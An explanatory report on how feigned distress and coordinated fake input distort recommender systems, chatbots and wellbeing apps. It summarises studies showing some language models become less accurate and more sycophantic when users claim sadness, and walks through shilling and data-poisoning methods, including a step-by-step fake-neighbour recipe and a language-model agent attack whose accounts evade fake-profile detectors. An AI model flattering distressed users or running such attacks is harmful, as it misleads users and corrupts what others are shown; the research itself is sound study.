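TikTok does not publish its formula, but a simple moving average, like the one in the keyboard-and-mouse music system, shows why a short act can outlast itself. Suppose a service keeps a sadness score between 0 and 1 and updates it after every video:

new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × signal.

The signal is 1 if the person watches a sad video to the end and 0 if they do something neutral. If someone starts with a score of 0 and feigns sadness five times in a row, their score rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59 and then 0.67. Each neutral signal after that lowers the score by a fifth, so it is still 0.11 after eight neutral signals and falls below 0.1 only after the ninth.

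Prolonged faking adds little to the recovery time. Twenty false signals would push the score to 0.99, but 11 neutral ones would bring it back below 0.1, two more than before. A service that learned more slowly, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, would be harder to fool but slower to recover. Five false signals would raise its score only to 0.23, but it would then take 16 neutral ones to bring the score below 0.1.

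This recovery depends on the person ignoring sad videos afterwards while the service keeps offering them. If they still finish one sad video in every four after the joke is over, the score settles into a cycle between 0.17 and 0.34 and never drops below 0.1. By then the person is no longer faking, and the feed reflects an interest that the faking helped to create.

In the same toy model, a "not interested" button might count as −1 instead of 0. Two presses would lower the score from 0.67 to 0.07, while skipping would take ten videos to do the same.

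### Skipping, "not interested" and starting again

On TikTok, the button works better than skipping, at least for test accounts. Kaplan and colleagues developed a way to clone accounts to compare the two. They recorded the data that the app sends to TikTok as an account watches videos, changed it to appear to come from a new account, and sent it again. This gave the new account the same viewing history. Two clones can therefore start from the same point and behave differently, which makes this the cleanest measurement of distortion in any of the audits. The topics were cooking, fitness and betting, though, and nobody has published the same test for sadness.

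In the first experiment, the researchers cloned an account that had feigned an interest in cooking. Over the next 200 videos, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them. They made up 16% for clones that skipped them, a reduction of 47.5%, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "not interested", a reduction of 84.4%. That last share was not significantly different from the share for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The clones that used the "not interested" button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button's effect outweighed that of the viewing time.

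The researchers then ran 15 longer experiments, five for each subject. Rejecting videos worked better than skipping them in ten, and about as well in the other five. In the next phase, some accounts went back to watching the subject they had spent 200 videos turning down. The researchers called it a relapse if these accounts received significantly more videos on that subject than accounts that kept turning it down.

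| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The word "relapse" may overstate the problem. When an account starts watching cooking videos again, TikTok has new evidence of interest, and a good recommender should respond to it. To show that the system had retained the old interest, the researchers would have needed to compare these accounts with new ones that started watching cooking videos for the first time. The accounts that had used the button also had fewer cooking videos left to watch, so they had fewer chances to show renewed interest. Someone who has stopped faking sadness will probably see their feed recover sooner if they use the button, but the sad videos may return if they start watching them again out of habit.

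The "not interested" button is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video, and many people never find it. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, one woman said she had to mark related posts "not interested" several times to make up for finishing one long video. A user with obsessive compulsive disorder told the Post that the button no longer seemed to work for her. These accounts are consistent with the experiment, because a feed can improve by a statistically significant amount and still contain more unwanted videos than someone in distress can bear. The clones also rejected every unwanted video, which few people do.

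Evidence from YouTube is more discouraging. In a randomised experiment, Mozilla gave real users a button to reject videos. Depending on the user's group, pressing it sent YouTube "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history", or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then compared how often each group kept getting bad recommendations. Fortune (2022) reported that likes and dislikes had only a minimal effect. The experiment took place on a different platform several years ago, so it doesn't refute the TikTok result, but it suggests that a button's label is a poor guide to how much it changes recommendations.

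Other people stay away from the platform. Twelve of those interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them, and one described this as letting the system "cool down". A man whose feed had filled with videos about AI found fewer of them when he came back. In the moving-average example, a break would leave the score unchanged, since it changes only when a signal arrives. A break would help on a service that gives behaviour less weight as it ages, or one where the subject had become less popular in the meantime.

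TikTok also lets people restart their feed completely. Grover and Wang, two of its managers, explain that a refreshed feed looks like that of someone who has just signed up, and the system then learns again from new interactions. Followed accounts and existing settings stay the same, so someone who followed gloomy creators as part of the act would have to unfollow them separately. No audit described here has measured how completely a refresh removes an old interest. Even if it removed all trace of one, the new feed could still include sadness, because TikTok showed Amnesty's new French accounts sad videos within their first five minutes. A newer menu lets people turn 12 subjects up or down, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that mental health isn't one of them.

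## What happens when someone feigns distress to a chatbot or a wellbeing service?

A person can feign distress to a chatbot by typing one sentence, without any acting. That sentence can change the facts, advice and tone of the answer and, on some services, whether a relative receives an alert. Experiments so far have measured the chatbot's answer to that person, not what other users see.

### Scripted sadness and warmer models

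In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer and then tested their accuracy. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a friendlier style, keeping the content the same. They trained GPT-4o and four open models on the results, then asked both the original and warm versions factual questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some runs they added a first-person statement, such as one expressing sadness, anger or happiness.

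The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user claimed to be sad. The version later published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), puts the gap on plain questions at 7.43 points, which means sadness widened it by 60% rather than nearly doubling it. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. The gap was 12.1 points when the user combined an emotion with a mistaken belief, such as thinking that the Earth is flat.

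The researchers wrote the sad sentences themselves and nobody in the experiment was sad, so the results show how feigned sadness affects the model. They also apply to real sadness, because a sad person and a pretender who type the same words give the model identical input.

The 11.9 points compare two kinds of model and are not the effect of sadness on an ordinary chatbot. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the extra effect of sadness on the warm models:

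11.9 − 7.43 ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

If a user's claim to be sad didn't change the original models' error rate, it added about 4.5 errors per 100 questions for the warm models. If it added three for the original models, it added about 7.5 for the warm ones. The two gaps between the warm and original models' error rates aren't enough to show which is right.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of the errors. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies reduced overall accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. Ibrahim and colleagues had run a similar check with replies rewritten in a cold style, and accuracy mostly held up, but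 they tested only their three larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations. Both results could be right if any retraining makes small models less accurate, while larger ones lose accuracy mostly because of the warmth.

Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to 1,664 questions, and their warm models' scores did not consistently fall more than those of models not trained for warmth. On medical reasoning, emotional wording lowered a small Llama model's score by 14 percentage points and its warm version's by only four. They had trained this warm version on a smaller dataset designed to match the test tasks, so the result doesn't refute the *Nature* paper. But it suggests that the extra damage from sadness depends on how a developer makes a model warm.

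### Facts hold up better than advice

Adding a sad sentence to a prompt usually makes little difference to an ordinary model's factual accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing an emotion before questions on subjects including mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations. Three models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3.2, mostly scored about the same with or without it. Stronger wording, such as "I am extremely sad", had only slightly more effect. Results varied most on the social questions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also reports average changes in accuracy of less than 2%.

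The small models that Shi and colleagues tested struggled with emotionally worded medical questions. The untrained Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% with emotional wording, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of answering. Someone who feigned despair while asking about a drug dose might get a helpline number instead of the dose. The same model did better on mathematics with emotional wording, so the wording did not reduce its ability in general.

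A chatbot's advice seems easier to shift than its factual answers. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, wrote three stories about people planning something rash, such as quitting a job to write full-time with about 500 followers and a side income of $75 a month. In one version, the user stated the facts calmly over several messages. In another, the user also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. The researchers scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. The average rose from 18.6 in the calm version to 31.5 in the emotional one. Each score in the table averages 18 conversations.

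| Model | Calm user | Distressed user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The change for Claude Opus 4.8 was not statistically significant. Its more cautious replies show that a model does not have to become more agreeable when a user sounds desperate. Price did not predict which models would, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were also their makers' top models in the test.

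The scores probably overstate how much the advice changed. One of the scale's eight items is a supportive tone, so a reply that gave the same warning more kindly would score higher. Burnout is also a fact about the user's job. A friend might reasonably be more sympathetic to a resignation after learning that the work was making the person ill, and a chatbot that adjusts its advice for that reason is not necessarily flattering the user. But if the burnout is invented, the adjusted advice is wrong for the user.

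Most of these tests add emotion to a single question or a short script. *FIGS* (2026), which tested sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them unduly) over longer conversations, found that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. Feigning sadness throughout a long conversation may therefore distort the answers more than feigning it in a single sentence.

### From detection to an alert

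Chatbots detect distress mainly from wording and context. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote guides to the signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence, with examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI uses these guides to train the model and grade its answers. The model can calm the conversation, point the user to a crisis line or encourage them to contact someone they know. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so a feigned crisis can change which model answers.

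Chatbots differ in how they respond to distress. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, a general assistant, with two companion services, Replika and Character.AI. When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 mostly gave practical help, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI was about as likely to reply with nothing substantive as to engage directly. Someone who feigns distress to get sympathy might therefore get it from one service but only practical advice from another.

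A chatbot's response to distress can also involve other people. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can nominate a friend or relative. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour, and decide whether to send the alert. The alert gives the general reason for concern but doesn't include a transcript.

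Human reviewers should catch many software errors, such as a discussion of a novel flagged as distress. They are less likely to catch pretence, because they have no independent way to check how the person feels. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

OpenAI's announcements report the quality of its models' replies, but not the share of distressed users the detectors miss or the share of flags that are wrong. On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders judged 91% of GPT-5's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models often handled them badly.

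OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure is based on what people typed, so it presumably includes some who were joking, role-playing or testing the system. Because these conversations are rare, the company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Detectors of rare fakes make many wrong accusations for the same reason. The company's clinicians, who judged whether replies were desirable, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

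### When a false mood enters the memory

Many assistants store notes about a user and insert them as text at the start of later conversations. If someone jokes on Monday that life is pointless, the assistant might store "feels hopeless" and include that note in Thursday's conversation about pensions. In *ZifaMem* (2026), a companion design, emotional tags also affect which memories the system keeps and retrieves.

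Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this situation in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and asked seven models to judge each story, first as someone else's and then as the user's own. Even with no information about mood, the models dropped 28% to 46% of their negative judgments when replying to the supposed wrongdoer. The researchers then added a background note about the user's mood, much like a stored memory.

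In one example, a juror hid that he knew the defendant and pushed for a conviction. With no note about the user's mood, the model's reply mentioned that the juror perhaps should have disclosed the connection. With a note that the user had been feeling sad, the reply expressed understanding of his satisfaction at the verdict.

On average, background notes raised the share of dropped negative judgments by 12.9 percentage points when they mentioned loneliness, 10.3 when they mentioned distress and 7.8 when they mentioned joy, so much of the effect came from mentioning any mood. The models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little in response to background notes, but its share of dropped negative judgments rose by 16 points when the user had mentioned their distress in conversation. When the posts expressed unpopular opinions, several models often responded to a negative mood by avoiding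 the question, without endorsing the opinion.

The experiment inserted one correctly worded note just before the question. In practice, the system first has to store that note in its memory. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems on long invented dialogues. On the shorter version of the test, the systems identified the user's emotion correctly in 11% to 62% of cases. They correctly judged whether an emotional record needed updating at most 26% of the time. A false mood may therefore never be stored, but one that is stored could remain long after the user has stopped pretending.

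A good memory system might notice the contradiction if someone claimed to be miserable all month and later called it a happy month. The best of the five memory systems tested scored 0.28 out of 1 at detecting contradictions, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o-mini when given the whole conversation history. Human graders gave the five systems higher scores, between 0.41 and 0.47. But GPT-4o-mini scored 0.30 when it saw only the current message, so a system can evidently get some credit by guessing. Even the 0.28 may therefore not reflect any real ability to detect contradictions.

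Stored notes can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models sets of invented memories in *PersistBench*. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted the answer in 53% of the cases designed to test this, and stored beliefs or traits led to undue agreement in 97% of another set. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. The memories covered many subjects and did not focus on moods.

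A long conversation history can also make a model worse at understanding emotion in general. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted 20 unrelated conversations before each question about how someone would feel. Both models did substantially worse.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or intent to harm others. ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them temporarily, which should limit how long a false statement can do harm, although the company doesn't specify the period. In tests that spread the warning signs across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, but that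 score presumably reflects whether they matched the conversation, since the graders could not know whether the user had told the truth.

### Mood trackers and questionnaires

Wellbeing apps often ask users directly how they feel, through a daily mood rating or a depression questionnaire. False answers come mainly from people who exaggerate or hide symptoms on purpose and people who tap through the questions without reading them. Careless answers can bias the results as much as deliberately false ones.

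On the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Someone who picks every answer at random scores 13.5 on average and has an 88% chance of screening positive. The last question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, and three of its four possible answers could set off a crisis response.

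Suppose 1,000 people complete an app's questionnaire and 50 of them answer at random. About 44 of those 50 will screen positive. If 8% of the other 950 also screen positive, the app will flag 120 people, or 12% of the total, and more than a third of them will have answered at random. If the 50 had instead chosen "not at all" every time, the overall rate would have been 7.6%, just below the 8% among everyone else. When depression is uncommon among users, random answers therefore tend to inflate the rate of positive screens.

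Deliberate exaggeration has a similar effect, even when each answer changes only slightly. A person with a true score of 4 who moves every answer up one step scores 13.

Researchers treat very fast answers, long runs of the same option and contradictory replies to similar questions as signs of carelessness. They also insert instructions such as "choose 'several days' for this question". To detect exaggeration, psychologists ask about symptoms that sound serious but that few patients have. The PHQ-9 includes none of these checks, and a single tap on a sad face provides almost no data to check. The share of careless answers varies with the setting and the detection method, so a rate from paid survey-takers would be a poor estimate for mood-app users.

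False ratings can do further damage when an app uses them to decide when to offer support and then learns from the outcome. Suppose a user falsely reports feeling terrible, receives a breathing exercise and later honestly reports feeling fine. The app records a large improvement, although the user felt fine all along. With enough such records, the app would overestimate how well the exercise works and offer it to people who needed something else.

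No published study seems to have measured deliberate poisoning of a deployed wellbeing service, so it is unknown how many false reports it would take to change the support other users receive.

### Believing a pretender or doubting someone in distress

A service that can't tell real distress from feigned will sometimes help a pretender or turn away someone who needs help. Which error is worse depends on what the service does next. Let p be the probability that the distress is real, M the harm of withholding a response from someone who needs it, and F the harm of giving it to someone who doesn't. Responding does less harm on average when

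p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M).

If withholding a helpline number from a person in crisis is 99 times as harmful as showing it to a pretender, the chatbot should show it whenever the chance of real distress exceeds 1%. A false alert to a relative does more harm than a helpline number shown needlessly, because it frightens someone and takes up reviewers' time. If withholding a needed alert is only three times as harmful as sending a false one, the threshold rises to 25%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a service might give a helpline number to almost anyone who claims to be in despair, yet have a person check before it sends an alert.

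Repeated pretence makes later errors more harmful. A friend who has received two false alerts may respond slowly to a third, even if it is real. The calculation also assumes that the response helps people in distress. An alert to a parent may harm a teenager whose distress comes from home, so sending it could be a mistake even when the detector is right.

Factual accuracy involves no such trade-off. A wrong medical answer or false reassurance about a reckless plan is as bad for someone who is sad as for someone pretending to be. If a chatbot gave the same facts and warnings whatever mood the user claimed, feigned sadness could change only its tone and its offer of support.

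*FIGS* tested eight models from 2026 with an instruction to stick to the facts, and all eight became less sycophantic. But seven also failed significantly more often to acknowledge feelings or choices that deserved acknowledgement, a mistake most of the models had rarely made without the instruction. About half of these new failures were severe. An operator who uses a simple instruction to make a chatbot harder to manipulate may therefore make it colder to people who are telling the truth, much as the pupils accused of sadfishing found their classmates cold.

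## How much can a coordinated group distort what other people are shown?

One person who fakes sadness mostly changes their own feed. To change a stranger's feed, a group has to add enough false signals to the data a service pools from all its users. The group may be real people who agree on a plan, or one person running many fake accounts, which is called fake-profile injection or shilling. In the experiment with the largest effect described here, seven fake accounts put a product in the top ten recommendations of a third of the other users. But that experiment used data from only 1,429 people, and attacks on larger collections of film ratings reached at most a few percent of users.

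The experiments with fake profiles, reviews and playlists all used stored data. Typically, researchers add false ratings to a collection of old ones, retrain a recommender and compare its output with what it produced before. This isolates the distortion, because nothing else changes. But the people in a stored dataset can't react to a strange recommendation, and no moderator deletes the fakes during the experiment. Bellogín and Deldjoo (2021), in *Simulations for novel problems in recommendation*, point out that the field needs a definition of when simulated data are faithful to real data. The tests on live platforms measure how many bought likes and comments survive, but not how they affect what other people are shown.

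Most of the false inputs are also ratings rather than emotions, so there is much less evidence on faked feelings than on shilling in general.

### Fake neighbours

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. A simple version, the nearest-neighbour method, finds the users most similar to that person and averages their ratings of an item. Someone who wants it to promote a mournful song would need to raise the song's average rating among those users.

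1. Choose the listeners to reach, such as the fans of a popular singer.
2. Create accounts that rate many other songs as those fans do. These "filler" ratings make the accounts look like the fans' neighbours and also hide what they are for.
3. Have each account give the mournful song five stars. To bury the song instead, the accounts give it one star or promote its competitors.
4. Wait for the service to include the new ratings in its predictions.

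Suppose the service predicts a fan's rating by averaging the ratings of ten neighbours, and real fans give the song two stars on average. If three of the ten are fakes that give it five stars, the prediction rises from 2 to 2.9, and with six fakes it rises to 3.8. The fakes can be a tiny share of all accounts, because the prediction depends on their share of this fan's neighbours. Only people who have rated the song can count as neighbours, so an obscure song is an easy target. If only four real listeners have rated it, six fakes are enough to fill the other places.

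Many newer recommenders learn a position for every user and every song, like points on a map, rather than looking up neighbours. They then recommend songs close to the user. Fake profiles still work, because accounts that like both the popular singer and the mournful song move the two closer together.

### A guarantee for the average, not for the target

Yan and Van Roy, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009), studied how much damage such accounts can do. They mention a case in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommender so that it recommended a gay sex manual to people who looked at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

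They proved a limit for a class of recommenders they call linear:

distortion ≤ (1 ÷ n) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)).

Here r is the share of the data from manipulators, and n is the number of products the person has already rated. Distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, averaged over those n products. For like-or-dislike predictions, accuracy falls by at most the square root of half the distortion.

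If 10% of the data is fake and the person has rated 21 products, the distortion is at most 0.105 ÷ 21 = 0.005, and the loss of accuracy is at most about five percentage points. A system that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least about 75% of the time. If half of the data were fake, the person would need to have rated about 139 products for the same guarantee. The limit holds even if the manipulators work together and know every honest rating.

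A linear recommender's prediction is a weighted mix of the predictions it would make from the honest data alone and from the fake data alone. Each new rating from a real person is evidence about which of the two describes that person better, so the fake part loses weight as ratings accumulate. Nearest-neighbour methods don't reliably correct themselves, because a fake account can remain among the neighbours while honest users drop out. Yan and Van Roy tested this on stored Netflix ratings of 500 films, with fakes making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the accounts. Distortion stayed within the limit for a linear method and a closely related one, but far exceeded it for the nearest-neighbour method.

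This limit is less reassuring for the victim of a targeted attack, because it applies to the average over many products. Yan and Van Roy state that it gives no guarantee for any particular one. Multiplying both sides of the formula by n shows that the total distortion over all the products can reach 0.105 when 10% of the data is fake, however many products the person has rated. If the attackers could concentrate all of that distortion on one song, they could move its predicted rating by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost a whole star out of five.

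### How many fakes, and how far the target moves

Recent experiments mostly count the share of real users who find the target in their top ten, not how many places it gains.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate attack, in which one language-model agent directs others that each run a fake account. Some accounts test how the recommender responds, some rate ordinary items as camouflage, and the most trustworthy-looking ones promote the target item. An account that starts to look suspicious becomes inactive. The coordinating agent adjusts the plan over 18 rounds, using only the recommendations its fake accounts receive, as a real attacker would.

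On MovieLens-100K, a small collection of film ratings, the attack raised the share of users with an unpopular film in their top ten from 0.18% to 4.0%. The share rose from 0.06% to 1.8% on stored Netflix ratings and from 0.02% to 0.8% on another film collection. These increases were roughly 20- to 40-fold, but at least 96% of users in each case still didn't have the film in their top ten. In a separate test, the target's exposure grew steadily as the number of fake users increased from 0.5% to 3% of users.

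On MovieLens-100K, fake profiles with random ratings reached only 0.41% of users, and the best earlier attack reached 1.36%. The coordinated agents seem to have reached about three times as many users as that earlier attack. Their lead was much smaller when all the agent attacks ran on the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated agents reached 4.15% of users and their closest rival reached 3.5%, so a better language model may matter as much as better coordination. Common detectors of fake profiles caught only about a third of the coordinated agents' accounts, which suggests that the camouflage works.

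The choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested fake accounts that gave random ratings, using Amazon customers' ratings of musical instruments. With fake accounts equal to 3% of users, this crude attack put the target product in the top ten recommendations for 26% of real users on one recommender and 6% on another. The average customer in that dataset had rated only about seven products, so the recommenders had little genuine data to offset the fake ratings. A percentage from one of these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a service with richer data.

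Attackers can also use fewer accounts if they promote their target through a popular item. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes fake profiles that pair the target with this "trigger" item, so that the system starts recommending the target to people who like the trigger. In tests on four datasets and three recommenders, this increased the target's exposure even when fake accounts made up only 0.05% of users, or 500 per million.

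*AlignPoison* (2026) applies a similar idea to generative recommenders, which produce the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. The attacker wants the model to learn that the target follows a popular item. The attacker can choose the popular item using only public information, such as a shop's list of bestsellers or a video site's most-viewed page.

These attacks were simulated, but shilling also happens on real services. Yang and colleagues cite successful experiments on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, as well as reports by Amazon, Sony and eBay that they had suffered such attacks.

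### When the false input is a feeling

In the attacks described so far, a fake account submits a numerical rating or a click, and the recommender uses it directly. A system usually has to interpret a faked emotion first. If a service uses the wording of reviews, a sentiment detector or similar model must process the text, and it may not respond to a fake review as the attacker expects.

The simplest system would score each review from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) and average the scores. Suppose that a song has 200 honest reviews with a mean of +0.4, and a group adds 20 fake ones that the detector scores at −1. The new mean is

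(200 × 0.4 − 20) ÷ 220 = 0.27.

If the service recognises the fakes and gives each a fifth of the normal weight, they count as only four reviews, and the mean is

(200 × 0.4 − 4) ÷ 204 = 0.37.

The group would need more than 80 fake reviews to make the mean negative at full weight, and more than 400 at a fifth of that weight. The mean is much easier to pull down when a song has fewer reviews. With 10 honest reviews at the same average, the same 20 fakes would pull it down to −0.53. These numbers are invented, and how far the song would fall in the ranking also depends on how close its competitors' scores are.

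Real review-based recommenders learn from past data which words go with high ratings, rather than simply averaging sentiment, so the effect of faked enthusiasm is less predictable than the example suggests. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, trained a language model to write reviews that would raise a product's predicted rating. They added one review to each product's page and measured the change in its predicted rating, averaged over users who had not yet rated the product. For comparison, they added a copy of one of the product's real five-star reviews. They used three sets of Amazon reviews and one from Yelp. The table shows the range of average gains, in stars.

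| Recommender | What it uses | Copied five-star review | Generated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | Reviews only | 0.01–0.03 | 0.23–0.43 |
| NRCMA | Reviews, and who rated what | 0.02–0.03 | 0.05–0.09 |
| RMG | Reviews, and a network of users and products | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.19 |

The real reviews were sincerely positive but had almost no effect. Chiang and colleagues' explanation is that real reviews don't always contain the words the recommender responds to most strongly. The reason can't be that the products already had plenty of praise, since the generated reviews appeared on the same pages.

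In one example, researchers rewarded their model only for raising the rating, and it wrote a review of a presentation book that began "Perfect Love Great Quality Great Beautiful Great Well Great Amazing". This raised the predicted rating by 0.53 stars. The gain fell to 0.40 when they also rewarded fluent writing, and to 0.24 when they also wanted the text to be relevant to the product. A copied real review of the same book raised the rating by 0.009. So emotional words can have a strong effect, but the recommender responded more to the words themselves than to how pleased the customer seemed. The synonym attacks on sentiment detectors exploit a similar weakness.

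People also found the fluent reviews convincing. In a survey, 53 people rated them 4.03 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.00 for real reviews, and judged them more informative.

Chiang and colleagues measured predicted ratings, not positions in a list. Yan and Van Roy suspect that many films have nearly equal predicted ratings, in which case a change of a quarter of a star could move one past many others. The attack doesn't require retraining, because these recommenders read a product's latest reviews each time they make a prediction. In that sense it is input manipulation, except that the attacker supplies the false input and other people get the altered recommendation.

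### Machine-written praise

Yang and colleagues combined false ratings with false reviews. Their system, RAGAN, gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash some real reviews as examples and has it write matching text for each fake rating. The researchers then trained recommenders on data that included the fake profiles, which makes this a data poisoning attack. With DeepCoNN as the recommender, the target never appeared in real users' top ten before the attack. The table shows how often it appeared afterwards.

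| Data | Real users | Fakes at 0.5% of users | Users reached | Fakes at 3% of users | Users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, musical instruments | 1,429 | 7 | 33% | 43 | 56% |
| Amazon, car products | 2,928 | 15 | 18% | 88 | 46% |
| Yelp | 1,599 | 8 | 8% | 48 | 26% |

The seven fake accounts mentioned at the start reached a third of musical instrument customers, but the average product in that dataset had only 11 reviews, so seven more would be a large share of the total. On Yelp, where the average was 23 reviews, a similar number of accounts reached only 8% of users. A product with thousands of reviews would presumably be much harder to manipulate, although a newly released song might be as vulnerable as these instruments.

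Better writing made the attack stronger. An earlier system that wrote its reviews with GPT-2, a much older language model, reached 12% of the instrument customers with the same seven accounts. The two systems differ in other ways too, but Yang and colleagues also tested their own without the example reviews, and with 43 fakes it reached 41% of the customers instead of 56%. Limiting the attacker to half of the real data reduced the reach much less, to 52%. Models newer than Gemini 1.5 Flash could probably write more convincing reviews.

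These results don't isolate the effect of emotion, because the fake accounts supplied ratings, a believable shopping history and favourable text together, and no comparison changed only the feeling in the text. The attack even worked on recommenders that don't use reviews, reaching between 26% and 63% of the instrument customers with 43 fake accounts. Most of what looks like an attack on sentiment may therefore be an attack on ratings, with text added to make it more credible.

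Sellers can put emotion into the data without fake customers. Nazary and di Noia (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that use a language model to find items by their descriptions. They changed a few words in films' descriptions, such as by adding emotional keywords or borrowing phrases from related films. Even subtle changes shifted the final rankings and could promote obscure films or demote popular ones. This comes closer to a purely emotional attack, but borrowed phrases aren't emotional, and a description that calls a film heartbreaking may be accurate.

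The same reasoning should apply to mood tags, though these experiments don't cover them. On a service that lets listeners tag songs, 20 false "sad" tags would dominate a song with three genuine tags but hardly affect one with 2,000. They would also affect only listeners who ask for sad music or whom the service classifies as sad. On Deezer, listeners don't supply the mood labels, so a group couldn't change them directly.

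### Fans who coordinate

Some coordinated groups are made up of real users rather than fake accounts. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of what such groups can achieve. It describes how much influence a group gains when a fraction α of a platform's users agree on a rule for changing their own data, and the platform trains its model on everyone's data. One strategy is to link a chosen signal to a chosen label, so that the model gives that label whenever the signal appears.

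A small group can distort what other people are shown if the signal it manipulates is rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 listeners start using an unusual phrase in their posts and always set their mood to "sad". If another 25 listeners use the phrase in other moods, 80% of the examples now link it to sadness, although the group is only 0.1% of the listeners. A model that fits its data closely would tend to label anyone who uses the phrase as sad. If 10,000 other listeners used the phrase, the group would have almost no influence.

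Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested how fans could promote a new song by each adding it once to a playlist they already have. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, then suggests songs to continue other people's playlists. In the best strategy for small groups, each fan puts the new song right after the least popular song in their playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement may be the model's only evidence of what should follow such a track.

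The researchers trained a model that Deezer had released publicly on a million Spotify playlists from 2010 to 2017. The recommender is realistic, but the test was a simulation, so no Deezer or Spotify listener received the song. They measured amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the group changed. Multiplying amplification by the group's share gives the song's reach among other playlists.

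| Playlists changed | Amplification | Reach with coordinated placement | Reach with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

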